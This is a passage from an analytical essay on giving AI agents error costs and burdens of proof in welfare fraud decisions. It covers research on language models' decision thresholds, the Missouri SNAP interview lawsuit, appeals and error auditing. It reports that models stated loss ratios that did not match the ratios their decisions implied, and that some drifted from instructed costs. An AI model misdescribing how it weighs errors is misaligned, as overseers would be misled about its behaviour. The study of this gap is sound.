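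Britain's DWP is less specific. In February 2026 a minister, Andrew Western, told the UK Parliament that DWP makes automated decisions in some areas, tells claimants when it may have done so, and explains how to ask for a human review. In April he told Parliament that DWP was not using generative AI, including chatbots, to help people directly with benefit claims. He had earlier said that a human always makes the final decision on fraud and error, according to Dunton's *Digital and data challenges could hamper DWP's fraud strategy, NAO warns*. The National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation* (2026) gives two examples of how the department has used AI in trials, one to keep child maintenance payments flowing and the other to produce training materials for staff.

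Kansas seems to have gone further. Its labor department replaced a 1970s unemployment system with a platform that transcribes calls and handles "auto-adjudication", leaving staff the cases that need judgment, according to PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026). PYMNTS presents this as part of a move towards AI agents, but auto-adjudication can also mean software that applies fixed rules, as MiDAS did. Either way, the federal rules bar the software from making a fraud finding by itself.

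### Pilots and plans

DWP staff may get an AI assistant for casework. In May 2026, a proposal for one won a civil service competition and £50,000 of technical support (Horton, *DWP benefits AI tool wins Civil Service innovation challenge*, 2026). The government also wants computers to take over routine work in its employment service so that staff can spend more time talking to jobseekers, according to the official blog post *Building a modern employment service* (2026). In April 2026, Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs described a trial of an AI tool that assists staff but cannot decide claims.

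The British government is also piloting an agent for the public, built on Anthropic's model Claude. The agent starts by helping people find work and training, not with benefit decisions, according to *Anthropic selected to build government AI assistant pilot* in AI News. In *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*, the government promised to build it in small stages and test each one.

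Claimants may start using AI agents before benefit agencies do. Information Age's *'Can you do my tax?'* (2026) reports that Services Australia and the tax office are preparing for people to contact them through AI agents. If a claimant's AI agent reports the wrong wages, the agency will have to decide whether the claimant meant to deceive it, and the form may not show whether the claimant or the AI agent made the mistake.

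In *Governing with agentic AI*, the OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government (2026) warned that agents' capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them. Agencies could therefore have access to capable agents before they know how those agents weigh missed fraud against false accusations.

### Inferring a model's loss ratio

An agency cannot learn how a model weighs errors just by asking it. In May 2026 Yamin and colleagues compared models' stated loss ratios with the ratios that best explained their decisions. They tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical problems: heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. They asked each model for the probability that a patient had the condition, and separately asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision.

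Deferring also has a cost, so the researchers had to estimate three costs instead of two. They assumed that a model chooses with some randomness but favors options with lower expected costs, and they found the costs that made its actual choices most likely. This method recovers only the ratios between the costs, since doubling all three, along with the amount of randomness, would leave the predicted choices unchanged.

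In a benefit office, deferring would mean passing the case to a caseworker. Suppose a false accusation costs 10, a missed fraud 1 and a referral 0.5. The agent should drop the case if the probability of fraud is below 50%, refer it between 50% and 95%, and accuse only above 95%. If a referral costs 2 instead, the agent should never refer anyone, because either dropping the case or making an accusation will always have a lower expected cost. The cost an agent assigns to staff time could therefore determine whether staff see doubtful cases at all.

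The researchers then checked how often each model's decisions matched the ones that a given set of costs implied.

| | Costs the model stated | Costs inferred from its decisions | Costs inferred after the model was shown its own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
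| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The researchers chose the inferred costs to fit the decisions, which gives those costs an advantage in this comparison. Even allowing for this, the stated costs fit the decisions badly. Models often stated a higher loss ratio than their decisions implied, meaning that their decisions gave less weight to missed illness than their stated ratios did. A benefit agency that asked an agent for its loss ratio and wrote the answer in a policy document could be badly misled.

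The researchers also told the models which error costs to use. The inferred cost ratios usually moved towards the target, though some fell short, some overshot and a minority moved away from it. GPT-5's ratio moved away from the target in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1's did so most often. GPT-5 with high reasoning most often came close to the target, while Llama most often overshot it.

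When the researchers gave the models the true probability of illness, the models deferred less, as if deferring now carried a higher penalty relative to a wrong diagnosis. If the same happens in benefit offices, giving an agent a risk score could lead it to refer fewer doubtful cases to staff, even though nobody told it to.

### Emergency triage with newer models

In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, published in August 2026, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues tested newer models on a simpler choice, whether to send a patient to an emergency department. They gave GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of DeepSeek V4, each at three levels of reasoning, invented cases that doctors had written and classified.

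The poor results of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that reportedly ran on GPT-5-mini, prompted the study. In an earlier test, it caught only about 48% of emergencies and wrongly referred about 10% of other patients. With 64 emergencies among the 576 cases, that means about 33 missed emergencies and 51 unnecessary referrals. Without any instructions about error costs, other models in the main comparison caught 94% to 100% of emergencies and wrongly referred 12% to 28% of other patients.

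These differences had little to do with how well the models recognised an emergency. Given a random emergency and a random non-emergency, each model would rate the real emergency as more likely to be one at least 95% of the time. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals.

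This last result is slightly better than the loss ratio alone can explain, because a lower threshold normally produces more false alarms as well as fewer misses. Decisions based on GPT-5-mini's probabilities would also have caught more emergencies than ChatGPT Health did at the same rate of false alarms. ChatGPT Health's decisions were therefore probably inconsistent as well as badly weighted, though the researchers could not test the service itself because the company had withdrawn that version.

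Without instructions, the models' loss ratios indicated a moderate to strong preference for avoiding missed emergencies, and the ratios changed with the level of reasoning. An agency could therefore change how its agent weighs errors by upgrading the model or by lowering the reasoning level to save money.

The researchers tested whether models would follow instructions by giving them seven loss ratios, from 1/100 to 100, in ordinary language. GPT-5.4 followed the ratios closely even with minimal reasoning. The DeepSeek models and GPT-5-mini did so when they used reasoning, but barely responded to the ratios without it. The Claude models adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios.

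The Claude models responded too weakly to some ratios, including 1/10, the ratio in Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty persons to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Suppose an agency tells its agent to use that ratio, which means accusing people only when the chance of fraud is at least 90.9%, but the agent acts as if the ratio were 1/4 and accuses people at 80%. If it accused 100 people whose chance of fraud averaged 85%, it would catch about 85 frauds and make about 15 false accusations. If a false accusation is ten times as bad as a missed fraud, those 15 do as much harm as 150 missed frauds.

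Following the ratio perfectly would not help if the probabilities were wrong. Most of the models ranked patients well but gave poorly calibrated probabilities, so events they rated 90% likely might happen more or less often than that. The researchers could partly correct for this by using cases doctors had already reviewed to choose each model's threshold.

### Small models and missing costs

Small models matter to benefit agencies because they can run on an agency's own computers, which keeps claimants' records away from outside companies. In October 2026 Yamin and colleagues tested six small models from Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 families. The 200 test cases came from 20 datasets on subjects such as finance, medicine and education. In one case, a student had passed none of nine courses, and the model had to decide whether to offer support. Unnecessary support had a stated cost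 of 100 and failing to prevent a dropout a cost of 1,000, so offering support was the right choice if the student's chance of dropping out was at least 9.1%.

When the models answered without step-by-step reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just given. They also changed their probabilities when the researchers mentioned the costs, even though the evidence about the student was the same. The change was typically 16 to 24 percentage points after allowing for random variation. If an agency told such a model how harmful false accusations are, the model might change its reading of the evidence as well as its threshold for making an accusation, and the agency would find it hard to tell which had changed.

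The researchers also replaced one or both costs with irrelevant details in half of the cases. The models were supposed to say which costs were missing, if any, and to decide only if none were. Without step-by-step reasoning, they gave the right answer in only 11% to 43% of cases. A model that always answered that nothing was missing would have scored 50%. This failure is worrying because agencies rarely state what a false accusation costs, and a model that does not notice the omission will decide anyway.

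Reasoning and extra training helped a great deal, though unevenly.

| | Without step-by-step reasoning | With reasoning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that contradict the model's own probability | About 25% to 50% | 5% to 8% for three larger models, 15% to 50% for the smaller ones | Under 2% for three larger models, on familiar types of question |
| Correctly identifying which cost, if any, is missing | 11% to 43% | At most 87% | 85% for the smallest Gemma model, at least 93% for the others |

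Fine-tuning means further training on examples of the task. The best results in the table's last column came from two kinds of fine-tuning. One taught models to reason through the decision, and the other taught them to give a short answer about missing costs. Models that had to do both jobs at once made worse decisions. The researchers therefore used one fine-tuned model to check that both costs were present and another to decide the complete cases. For five of the six models, this arrangement got the whole task right in 88% to 99% of cases.

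The gains were smaller when the costs appeared in an unfamiliar form. Models trained to give short answers still made decisions that contradicted their own probabilities in 16% to 43% of cases when a whole type of question was new to them. A benefit agency's instructions might well be new in this way. The study tested only whether decisions were consistent with a model's own probabilities, so a model would pass if it assigned a very high probability to an honest claimant lying and then accused them.

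### Ranking homeless households

*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) is the closest of these experiments to benefit work. It used real records from homelessness services in St. Louis and asked two small models which household in each pair should get scarce long-term housing. The researchers used these comparisons to build complete rankings of 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people, then repeated the whole process.

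The second rankings were often very different from the first. On a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship, the two Llama rankings scored between 0.13 and 0.25, and the two DeepSeek rankings between 0.03 and 0.48. Whether a family got housing could therefore depend on which run of the software the office used. Neither model's rankings agreed much with the official vulnerability scores, with correlations between −0.20 and 0.22.

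The comparison with official scores puts the models at a slight disadvantage, because their instructions mentioned household need and limited resources but not the official rule that the most vulnerable come first. The official scores were also poor at predicting which households caseworkers had housed. Among single adults, one of the two official scores did better than the models, but the other did slightly worse than Llama.

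Both models were small and old by 2026 standards because the researchers would not send the records to an outside company. In a separate test on ten published pairs of households, larger models mostly gave the same answer each time they were given a pair. However, they favoured the household in greater need in some pairs and the one more likely to stay housed in others, as untrained people had. Telling a model which aim to pursue might fix that inconsistency, but better instructions may do little for a small model that gives different answers about the same household.

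A blank answer was often among the answers that best explained a household's position in the rankings, sometimes raising it and sometimes lowering it. The models had no instructions for handling blank answers, so they were in effect applying an unwritten rule about missing evidence.

### From patients to claimants

The method used in the medical studies should work well for benefits. An agency can ask a model for the probability of fraud in a set of old cases, ask separately what it would do in each, and infer the loss ratio from the two sets of answers, without access to the model's internals. The finding that default ratios vary between models should also hold for benefits, since nothing about it is specific to medicine.

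The default ratios may not transfer to benefit cases, because sending a patient to hospital unnecessarily wastes time and money but is meant to help them, while accusing a claimant unnecessarily harms them. Yamin and colleagues recommend that a medical system without instructions either ask for them or use a clearly stated default that puts safety first. In triage, this means acting on fairly weak evidence. A benefit agent with the same default would accuse people on fairly weak evidence. A model might well have a different default for fraud, but the three studies by Yamin and colleagues did not test benefit cases.

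Fraud is also rarer than emergencies were in the triage cases, where 64 of 576 patients (11%) had one. If a system caught 94% of those emergencies and wrongly flagged 12% of the other patients, about half of its flags would be correct. With the same error rates, if only 2% of claimants were committing fraud, about 14% of its flags would be correct.

The main triage comparison used the 576 cases in which doctors were clear about whether the patient needed emergency care and left out 384 in which they were unsure. Benefit agencies have much less reliable answers to test against, because their records show only whom officials accused, and in Michigan most of the reviewed accusations were wrong. An agency that used such records to set its agent's threshold would make the agent repeat those mistakes.

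Real case files are messier than the short descriptions in these tests. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) tried language models on caseworkers' notes at a Canadian child welfare agency. The models could help show whether a family was making progress towards its agreed goals, but they missed the kinds of cases that called for a social worker's judgment, which were the ones staff most wanted help with. Deciding whether a claimant meant to deceive an agency may call for similar judgment.

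The medical studies also gave each model all the evidence at once and asked for a single decision. A benefit agent might choose which payslips to request, set a deadline and close the case if nothing arrived. A test that used only complete files would not catch an agent that followed a 90.9% threshold perfectly whenever it weighed evidence but closed the case against anyone who missed a deadline. In the first section's example, that agent would falsely accuse all 1,470 honest people who did not reply to the agency's letter, even though the chance of fraud among everyone who did not reply was 42%.

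## Setting error costs and burdens of proof for an AI agent

An AI agent that can request records, hold a payment, raise a debt and impose a penalty needs more than one loss ratio, because each action does a different amount of harm when taken wrongly. An agency could assign a loss to each mistake and add rules for missing evidence. Models do not always follow such instructions closely, and the values used here are invented, but working through a case shows which rules still hold when the numbers change.

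### One suspected overpayment

Suppose a missed overpayment has an error cost of 10 units. Each action the agent could take has its own error cost if the person's payments were correct, so each has its own threshold for taking it.

| Action | Cost if the payments were correct | Threshold, compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Request records | 1 | 9% |
| Hold payment | 20 | 67% |
| Raise a debt | 50 | 83% |
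| Impose a fraud penalty | 200 | 95% |

The agent has to compare the total expected losses of all its options and choose the option with the smallest. When the chance of an overpayment is 85%, raising a debt has an expected loss of 7.5 units (a 15% chance of a 50-unit mistake), slightly less than the 8.5 units for doing nothing. But requesting records has an expected loss of only 0.15 units, so the agent shouldn't raise a debt just because the chance of an overpayment has passed the 83% threshold in this table.

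With these figures it would never do more than request records, because they assume that every action recovers the full 10 units from an overpaid person. A letter asking for payslips recovers nothing by itself, and some people will ignore it or spend the money in the meantime. The agency therefore also has to estimate how much of the loss remains after each action. Suppose 4 units remain after a records request, 2 after a hold (which protects future payments but not past ones) and none after a debt. If p is the chance of an overpayment, the expected loss is

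p × (loss that remains) + (1 − p) × (cost if the payments were correct)

| Chance of an overpayment | Do nothing | Request records | Hold payment | Raise a debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 2.5 | 11.0 | 25.0 |
| 85% | 8.5 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 7.5 |
| 92% | 9.2 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| 97% | 9.7 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The agent should do nothing below 14%, request records between 14% and 90%, hold payment between 90% and 94%, and raise a debt only above 94%. The threshold for raising a debt is 94% rather than 83% because the agent now compares a debt with gentler responses as well as with doing nothing.

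The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Request records above | Hold payment above | Raise a debt above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 14% | 90% | 94% |
| All losses from overpayments are twice as large | 8% | 83% | 88% |
| 8 units remain after a records request | 33% | 76% | 94% |
| 1 unit remains after a records request | 10% | Never | 98% |
| A wrongful hold costs 5 units | 14% | 67% | 96% |
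| A wrongful hold costs 35 units | 14% | Never | 92% |

Requesting records is the best choice over a wide range in every row, and the threshold for a debt never falls below 88%. The threshold for a hold varies much more. A wrongful hold might do 5 units of harm to someone with savings and 35 to a family about to miss the rent, so an agent that doesn't know the recipient's situation has no good basis for stopping payments.

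The fraud penalty needs a separate calculation because it depends on intent. In DWP's figures, fraud makes up about 69% of overpaid money. If the same share applied to cases, an agent that was certain of an overpayment but knew nothing else would have about a 69% chance of being right if it alleged fraud, far short of 95%. Once the money has been recovered as a debt, a penalty adds only deterrence. If deterrence is worth 2 units, and a wrongful penalty does 150 units more harm than a wrongful debt, the threshold for imposing a penalty is 150/152, or about 99%. An agent should leave the decision to penalize to staff, as the American unemployment rules require.

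### What silence proves

Suppose the agency writes to 1,000 people, of whom 100 are overpaid. If 30% of the overpaid people and 25% of the others don't reply, that leaves 30 overpaid people and 225 correctly paid people who haven't replied. The chance that someone who didn't reply is overpaid is therefore 30/255, or about 12%, compared with 10% for everyone who was sent a letter. On the starting figures, that is too low to justify a request for records, let alone a debt.

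An unanswered letter here multiplies the odds of an overpayment by 1.2 (30% divided by 25%). Raising the probability from 10% to the 94% needed for a debt would require multiplying the odds by 135. An AI agent can send reminders at almost no cost, and if it counted each unanswered letter as fresh evidence, 27 letters would be enough to reach 94%, even if all of them had gone to the same old address. If that address never worked, the letters after the first provide no further evidence.

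Whether people reply also depends on how the agency contacts them and how much time it gives them. Daw and colleagues cite an experiment in Boulder County, Colorado, in which people reminded of a flexible interview by text were 10% more likely to complete it than people reminded by post. They also cite a study in which giving people less time to reschedule an interview led more of them to lose food assistance, including some who were eligible.

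### A duty to reply needs a working phone line

Missouri's food assistance programme shows how an agency can penalise applicants for a failure to respond that it caused. According to *Holmes et al v. Knodell* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri, 2024), the state's software automatically refused any application without a completed interview after 30 days, however hard the applicant had tried to arrange one. The phone line was open until 6 p.m., but in the first half of 2023 it routinely began turning callers away by 2 p.m. In July 2023, it turned away 64,053 calls to the interview queue. Only callers who reached the queue were offered the chance to book an appointment. The state also rang most applicants once, but the system never rang again if they pressed a key to say they were busy.

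In January 2022, Mary Holmes, who had throat cancer and no internet access, paid a relative to drive her to an office, where staff would not interview her. Three days later she called, was told 472 people were ahead of her, and waited two hours without reaching anyone. The next day there were 692 people ahead of her. The state refused her application in February, although it did not dispute that she was eligible. Using the *Mathews* factors, the judge held that she had a strong interest in getting food, that the system created a high risk of wrongful refusals, and that it was arbitrary to refuse applicants on the thirtieth day regardless of their efforts to get an interview.

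The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri's *Order* (2025) sets a rule that an agency could give to an AI agent almost unchanged. Missouri may not reject applicants for missing the interview if they made "reasonable attempts" to complete it. Two calls turned away by the system, two waits of more than 15 minutes each, a logged office visit or a booked appointment is enough. The state must also call each applicant at least once, after sending a text message to say the call is coming. An AI agent should also have to check call logs, returned post and office visits before it records anyone as not responding.

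The order also sets targets for the whole system. At least 90% of callers should wait no more than 20 minutes, and no more than 20% of applications should be refused because of a missed interview. In March 2025, the average wait on the interview line had been almost 50 minutes, and the judge put the share of such refusals at 48%. NCLEJ's *SNAP Advocates Defend Victories in Lawsuit Over Missouri SNAP Dysfunction* (2025), a statement from the applicants' lawyers, gives 37% for that September, but as a share of refusals, so it is not directly comparable with the 20% target. Missouri appealed, arguing that the applicants had no case because they now had their benefits and that the order went much further than needed to help them. Courthouse News Service's *Missouri resists SNAP reforms at Eighth Circuit* reported that the appeal judges had heard arguments and gave no date for a ruling.

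The standard staffing formula for call centres can underestimate how many people a benefits office needs to answer its phones, because it assumes that callers who hang up never ring back. Daw and colleagues built a model in which most of them do, some within hours and others after days, because they still need food. They fitted it to one Missouri call centre and estimated that only about 620 of its 2,930 daily calls came from people newly seeking benefits. The rest came from people ringing back or renewing. The centre had 52 staff. To bring the average wait below a minute, it would need 125 under the standard formula and 194 under the model.

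These staffing figures are rough. The court data did not track repeat calls, so the researchers tried a range of plausible assumptions, and at that centre their estimates of how long callers waited for an answer were off by an average of 27 minutes. At another centre the two methods gave the same number. But the basic mechanism is convincing, so requiring fewer contacts can help as much as hiring. Daw and colleagues estimate that the state could get waits below two minutes without new staff if people renewed once a year instead of every six months.

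An AI agent could easily make this problem worse, because it can send thousands of letters overnight to people who then ring the same few staff. Suppose that, in the earlier example, half of the people who would have replied can't get through by phone. Then 65% of overpaid people and 62.5% of the rest would be silent, and a silent person would have a 10.4% chance of having been overpaid, compared with 10% overall. A rule that treated silence as proof of overpayment would wrongly catch about 560 of the 900 correctly paid people instead of 225. The agency should therefore limit the agent's letters to the number that its staff can handle replies to. If 60% of recipients ring once and staff can answer 3,000 calls a week, the limit is 5,000 letters a week. If waits still grow too long, the agency should pause every deadline.

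### Who must find the records

The agent should search the records its own agency holds before asking the claimant for anything. In its child benefit rollout, HMRC stopped payments to 23,794 claimants and later cleared 5,327 of them (22%) using payroll records. If a wrongful hold costs 20 units, checking those records first would have saved about 4.5 units per case. That would have justified the search even if it cost four times as much as a wrongful request for records.

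If the agency's own records don't settle the matter, the next step depends on who can get the evidence more easily. An employer can usually produce five-year-old wage records more easily than a former employee can, and many agencies have the power to demand them. But writing to an employer reveals that a worker is under suspicion, so the agent should first give the claimant a chance to send the records. Claimants are the best source on matters such as who lives with them or why a relative sent them money.

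When nobody can find a record, an agency trying to reclaim money should lose, because it chose when to check and could have checked before the payslips disappeared. A missing document should never by itself create a debt for past payments. For a new claim or a future payment, it is fairer to expect claimants to supply what they can reasonably get, and to withhold payment until it arrives if they had a working way to reply.

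### When the agent must stop and refer a case

The agent can also weigh the cost of referring a case to staff. Suppose a referral costs 3 units, including the delay, and always settles the case correctly. On the starting figures, the agent should then refer any case with a 67% to 94% chance of an overpayment. It would never hold a payment on its own authority, because referral has a lower expected cost in every case that might have justified a hold. If referrals cost more than about 3.7 units, the agent should never make one. Long queues for caseworkers can push the cost above that level, so an agency with long queues should require some referrals by rule.

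The agent should send any case with conflicting evidence to staff, regardless of the calculation, because its probability may be badly wrong. If it reports 97% but is right only 90% of the time in such cases, raising a debt has an expected cost of 5 units instead of 1.5. It should do the same with cases that depend on intent and those where a mistake would do much more harm than the schedule assumes, such as when a claimant is disabled or faces eviction. If the only evidence is a claimant's silence or an averaged income, nothing supports a debt, so the agent should close the case or look for better evidence before involving a caseworker.

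### What continues during an appeal

Collecting a past debt can usually wait. Suppose claimants win 30% of appeals against debts of £1,000, and the agency permanently loses 5% of each valid debt if it waits six months to collect. Waiting then costs the agency an average of £35 per appeal. If it collects immediately, it takes an average of £300 per appeal that claimants don't owe, and they go without that money for six months. Waiting is better if losing each of those pounds for six months does claimants more than 12p of harm, which seems very likely for people on low incomes. The agent should therefore stop deductions and tax-refund seizures as soon as an appeal arrives, as the Robodebt Royal Commission generally recommended for disputed debts.

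Future payments are harder to decide on, because money paid to an ineligible person may never come back. If claimants again win 30% of appeals, and the agency could later recover half of what it wrongly pays, continuing to pay is better only if withholding a pound from an eligible person does more than £1.17 of harm. That is plausible when the benefit is a family's only income, since missing £800 of rent can lead to an eviction that costs far more. It is less plausible when the benefit is a small supplement to a good salary. Under a sensible rule, the agency would continue subsistence benefits until the first independent decision, unless it suspects identity theft and nobody has come forward to prove who they are. It could stop other payments sooner.

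Some people would appeal only to delay the decision, which would lower the share of successful appeals and strengthen the case for stopping payments during appeals. The agency can limit such appeals by deciding them quickly. Continuing the payments gives it a reason to do so, whereas an agency that has already stopped paying loses nothing by being slow.

### Measuring both errors

An agent that requires 94% certainty may still be wrong much more than 6% of the time, because its probabilities may be inaccurate. The agency needs to check three random samples by hand: debts the agent raised, cases it let pass, and cases it closed because someone did not reply. If 12 of 400 sampled debts are false, the error rate is about 3%, give or take 1.7 percentage points. If 20 of 1,000 sampled passed cases contain an overpayment, the agent is missing overpayments in about 2% of the cases it passes, give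 or take 0.9 points. Reviewers should not know what the agent decided, since they might otherwise just agree with it.

The sample of silent people is the hardest to check. Suppose staff phone and visit 200 of them, reach 120 and find that 90 were correctly paid. The agency knows only that between 45% and 85% of the 200 were correctly paid, because any number of the other 80 may have been. It should publish that range, since counting the people it couldn't reach as fraudsters, or leaving them out, would hide the uncertainty.

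Even a low error rate can harm a lot of people. If the agent raises 50,000 debts and 3% are false, it makes 1,500 false accusations. An agency could decide in advance how many it will tolerate in a year and stop the agent when checks on a random sample of debts suggest that it has passed that number. A sample of 400 is too small for this, because a 3% error rate in the sample would be consistent with anywhere from about 660 to 2,340 false debts overall. Estimating the rate to within half a percentage point would take about 4,500 checks, a lot of work but reasonable for an agency demanding money from 50,000 people.

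An annual limit may also come too late, because software can repeat one mistake in every case. If half of those 50,000 debts rely on a faulty wage feed, 25,000 may be wrong even though the agent gave each a 97% chance of being right. The agent should begin with a small batch, say 200 debts, and wait for staff to check them before going on to 2,000. It should start again with a small batch after any change to the model, the data or the letters. HMRC failed to do this before its child benefit rollout.

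Missouri's 20% limit on refusals for a missed interview is a cruder cap. It counts every such refusal, whether or not the person was eligible, and the state might meet it by refusing people for other reasons. But a court can check compliance every month from the agency's records, without investigating anyone's eligibility.

### Who should set the costs

An agency with a savings target should not decide how its agent's instructions weigh false accusations against missed fraud. A contractor paid according to the fraud it finds would be an even worse choice.

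*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, September 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how self-interest can distort an organisation's checks for faked information when it accepts or rejects applicants. Suppose acceptance is worth £100 to an applicant, faking the evidence costs £20, and being caught leaves the applicant £200 worse off than being accepted. Undetected faking gains the applicant £80, so faking pays only if the chance of being caught is below 40%, because 40% of £200 is £80. If checks wrongly flag honest applicants at a tenth of the rate at which they catch fakers, 40% detection means wrongly flagging 4% of honest applicants. Raising detection to 80% would double that share to 8% and deter nobody, since nobody is still faking.

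Real applicants vary, so raising checking above any particular level may still deter some who are worth deterring. In a simulation with 12,000 varied applicants, the organisation did best with a checking intensity of about 0.80 (on a scale from 0 to 1), while total welfare was highest at about 0.75. The organisation preferred more checking because it did not bear the harm to people it wrongly flagged. The gap is small, and its size depends on how much harm the researchers assumed.

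The paper's second result concerns the balance between penalties and checks. Would-be cheats respond to the chance of being caught multiplied by the loss if caught, so a high penalty with few checks can deter them as well as a low penalty with many. An organisation that ignores the harm of false accusations prefers the highest penalty allowed and few checks, because penalties cost it nothing. If it counts that harm, and the harm grows faster than the penalty, the best policy uses more checks and a lower penalty. Putting the values from one of the paper's simulations into its formula gives a penalty of 4.8 times the value of acceptance, with an 18% chance of detection. If the law allowed a penalty of 8 times that value, an organisation that ignored the harm would choose it and check only enough for an 11% chance of detection.

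A self-interested operator may therefore check too much when the penalty is fixed and too little when it can raise the penalty. Making the operator count the harm of false accusations would address both problems, while simply requiring more checks, or fewer, would not fix both. The model has important limits for welfare because it has no appeals and treats all applicants as either honest or deliberate cheats, when many overpayments come from mistakes.

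The legislature should set the error costs, or at least a narrow range for them, after hearing from claimants and publishing its reasons. The agency can then estimate probabilities and losses, and an independent auditor can check both. Legislatures also make mistakes. Dutch members of parliament pressed for tougher action on fraud, and South Africa's capped budget rewarded wrongful refusals. But voters, courts and claimants can challenge a specific published number, and a later government has to change it openly.

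### Can a right have a price?

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known argument against designing procedures by adding up costs and benefits, in his 1981 essay "Principle, Policy, Procedure". Writing mainly about criminal trials, he argued that a wrongful conviction causes both suffering and a moral harm, which is the injustice itself. The moral harm exists even if the punishment is light or nobody discovers the mistake, so a calculation that counts only suffering and money will protect innocent people too little. A false fraud finding does a similar moral harm, which losing the same amount of money by accident would not.

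Dworkin thought people have a right to procedures that give moral harm its proper weight and apply that weight consistently to everyone, but not to the most accurate procedure possible at any expense. This view allows a schedule of error costs if the 50 units for a wrongful debt include the injustice as well as the lost rent. It would rule out a lower figure for foreigners or any unpopular group.

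His argument does count against leaving everything to the schedule. If a legislature set the cost of a missed fraud at 99 times that of a false accusation, the formula would allow the agency to accuse people who had only a 1% chance of being guilty. Nobody should face an accusation that the agency believes is probably false, however much money is at stake. The rules should therefore include protections that no cost can override, such as a minimum standard of proof, evidence about the individual, reasons for the decision and a chance to answer. The agent would use the costs only to choose among the actions that those protections allow.

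If an agency refuses to put a number on an injustice, its cut-offs will still imply one, and claimants won't be able to see it. Some people will still feel that using any such number is wrong.

### Deterrence and gaming

Requiring strong proof could encourage fraud by letting more cheats escape punishment. Suppose an agency detects 40% of cheats and can prove its case against 90% of those it detects, so a cheat has a 36% chance of being punished. If a stricter standard lowers the 90% to 70%, the chance falls to 28%. The agency could restore deterrence by detecting 51% of cheats, for example by matching records more often, or restore some of it by raising the penalty. More detection is the better remedy, since a higher penalty also falls on people the agency wrongly accuses. An agency that can't afford more detection will have to accept somewhat weaker deterrence.

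False accusations weaken deterrence too, because deterrence depends on how much higher the expected penalty is for cheats than for honest people. If a £5,000 penalty falls on 36% of cheats and 10% of honest people, honesty saves a person £1,300 on average. If stricter proof changes those figures to 28% and 1%, honesty saves £1,350, so deterrence becomes slightly stronger even though more cheats escape.

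Publishing the thresholds might also help cheats avoid them, though the risk is greater for some kinds of information than others. If a fraudster learns that the agency investigates only absences of more than 12 weeks, they can come home after 11. Knowing that the agency needs 94% certainty before it raises a debt is less useful, because it does not show a fraudster how to bring the agent's estimate down to 93%. The agency can therefore publish its costs, standards of proof and measured error rates, while showing the exact triggers for an investigation only to an auditor or a court.

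Cofone and Strandburg recommend this kind of disclosure to different audiences, and they warn that officials can use fears of gaming to hide self-serving choices. They also don't count it as gaming when people act to avoid an unjustified decision against them. The agency loses nothing if claimants start keeping their payslips because they learn that the agent treats a missing one as suspicious.

Secrecy can even weaken deterrence. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, applicants respond to the chance of detection they expect, so if they underestimate hidden checks, those checks deter fewer of them at the same cost. If they overestimate the checks, secrecy deters more of them, but the agency is relying on a false belief that might not last. It could instead announce what share of all claims it checks at random, so that applicants know any claim might be checked but not how to avoid it.
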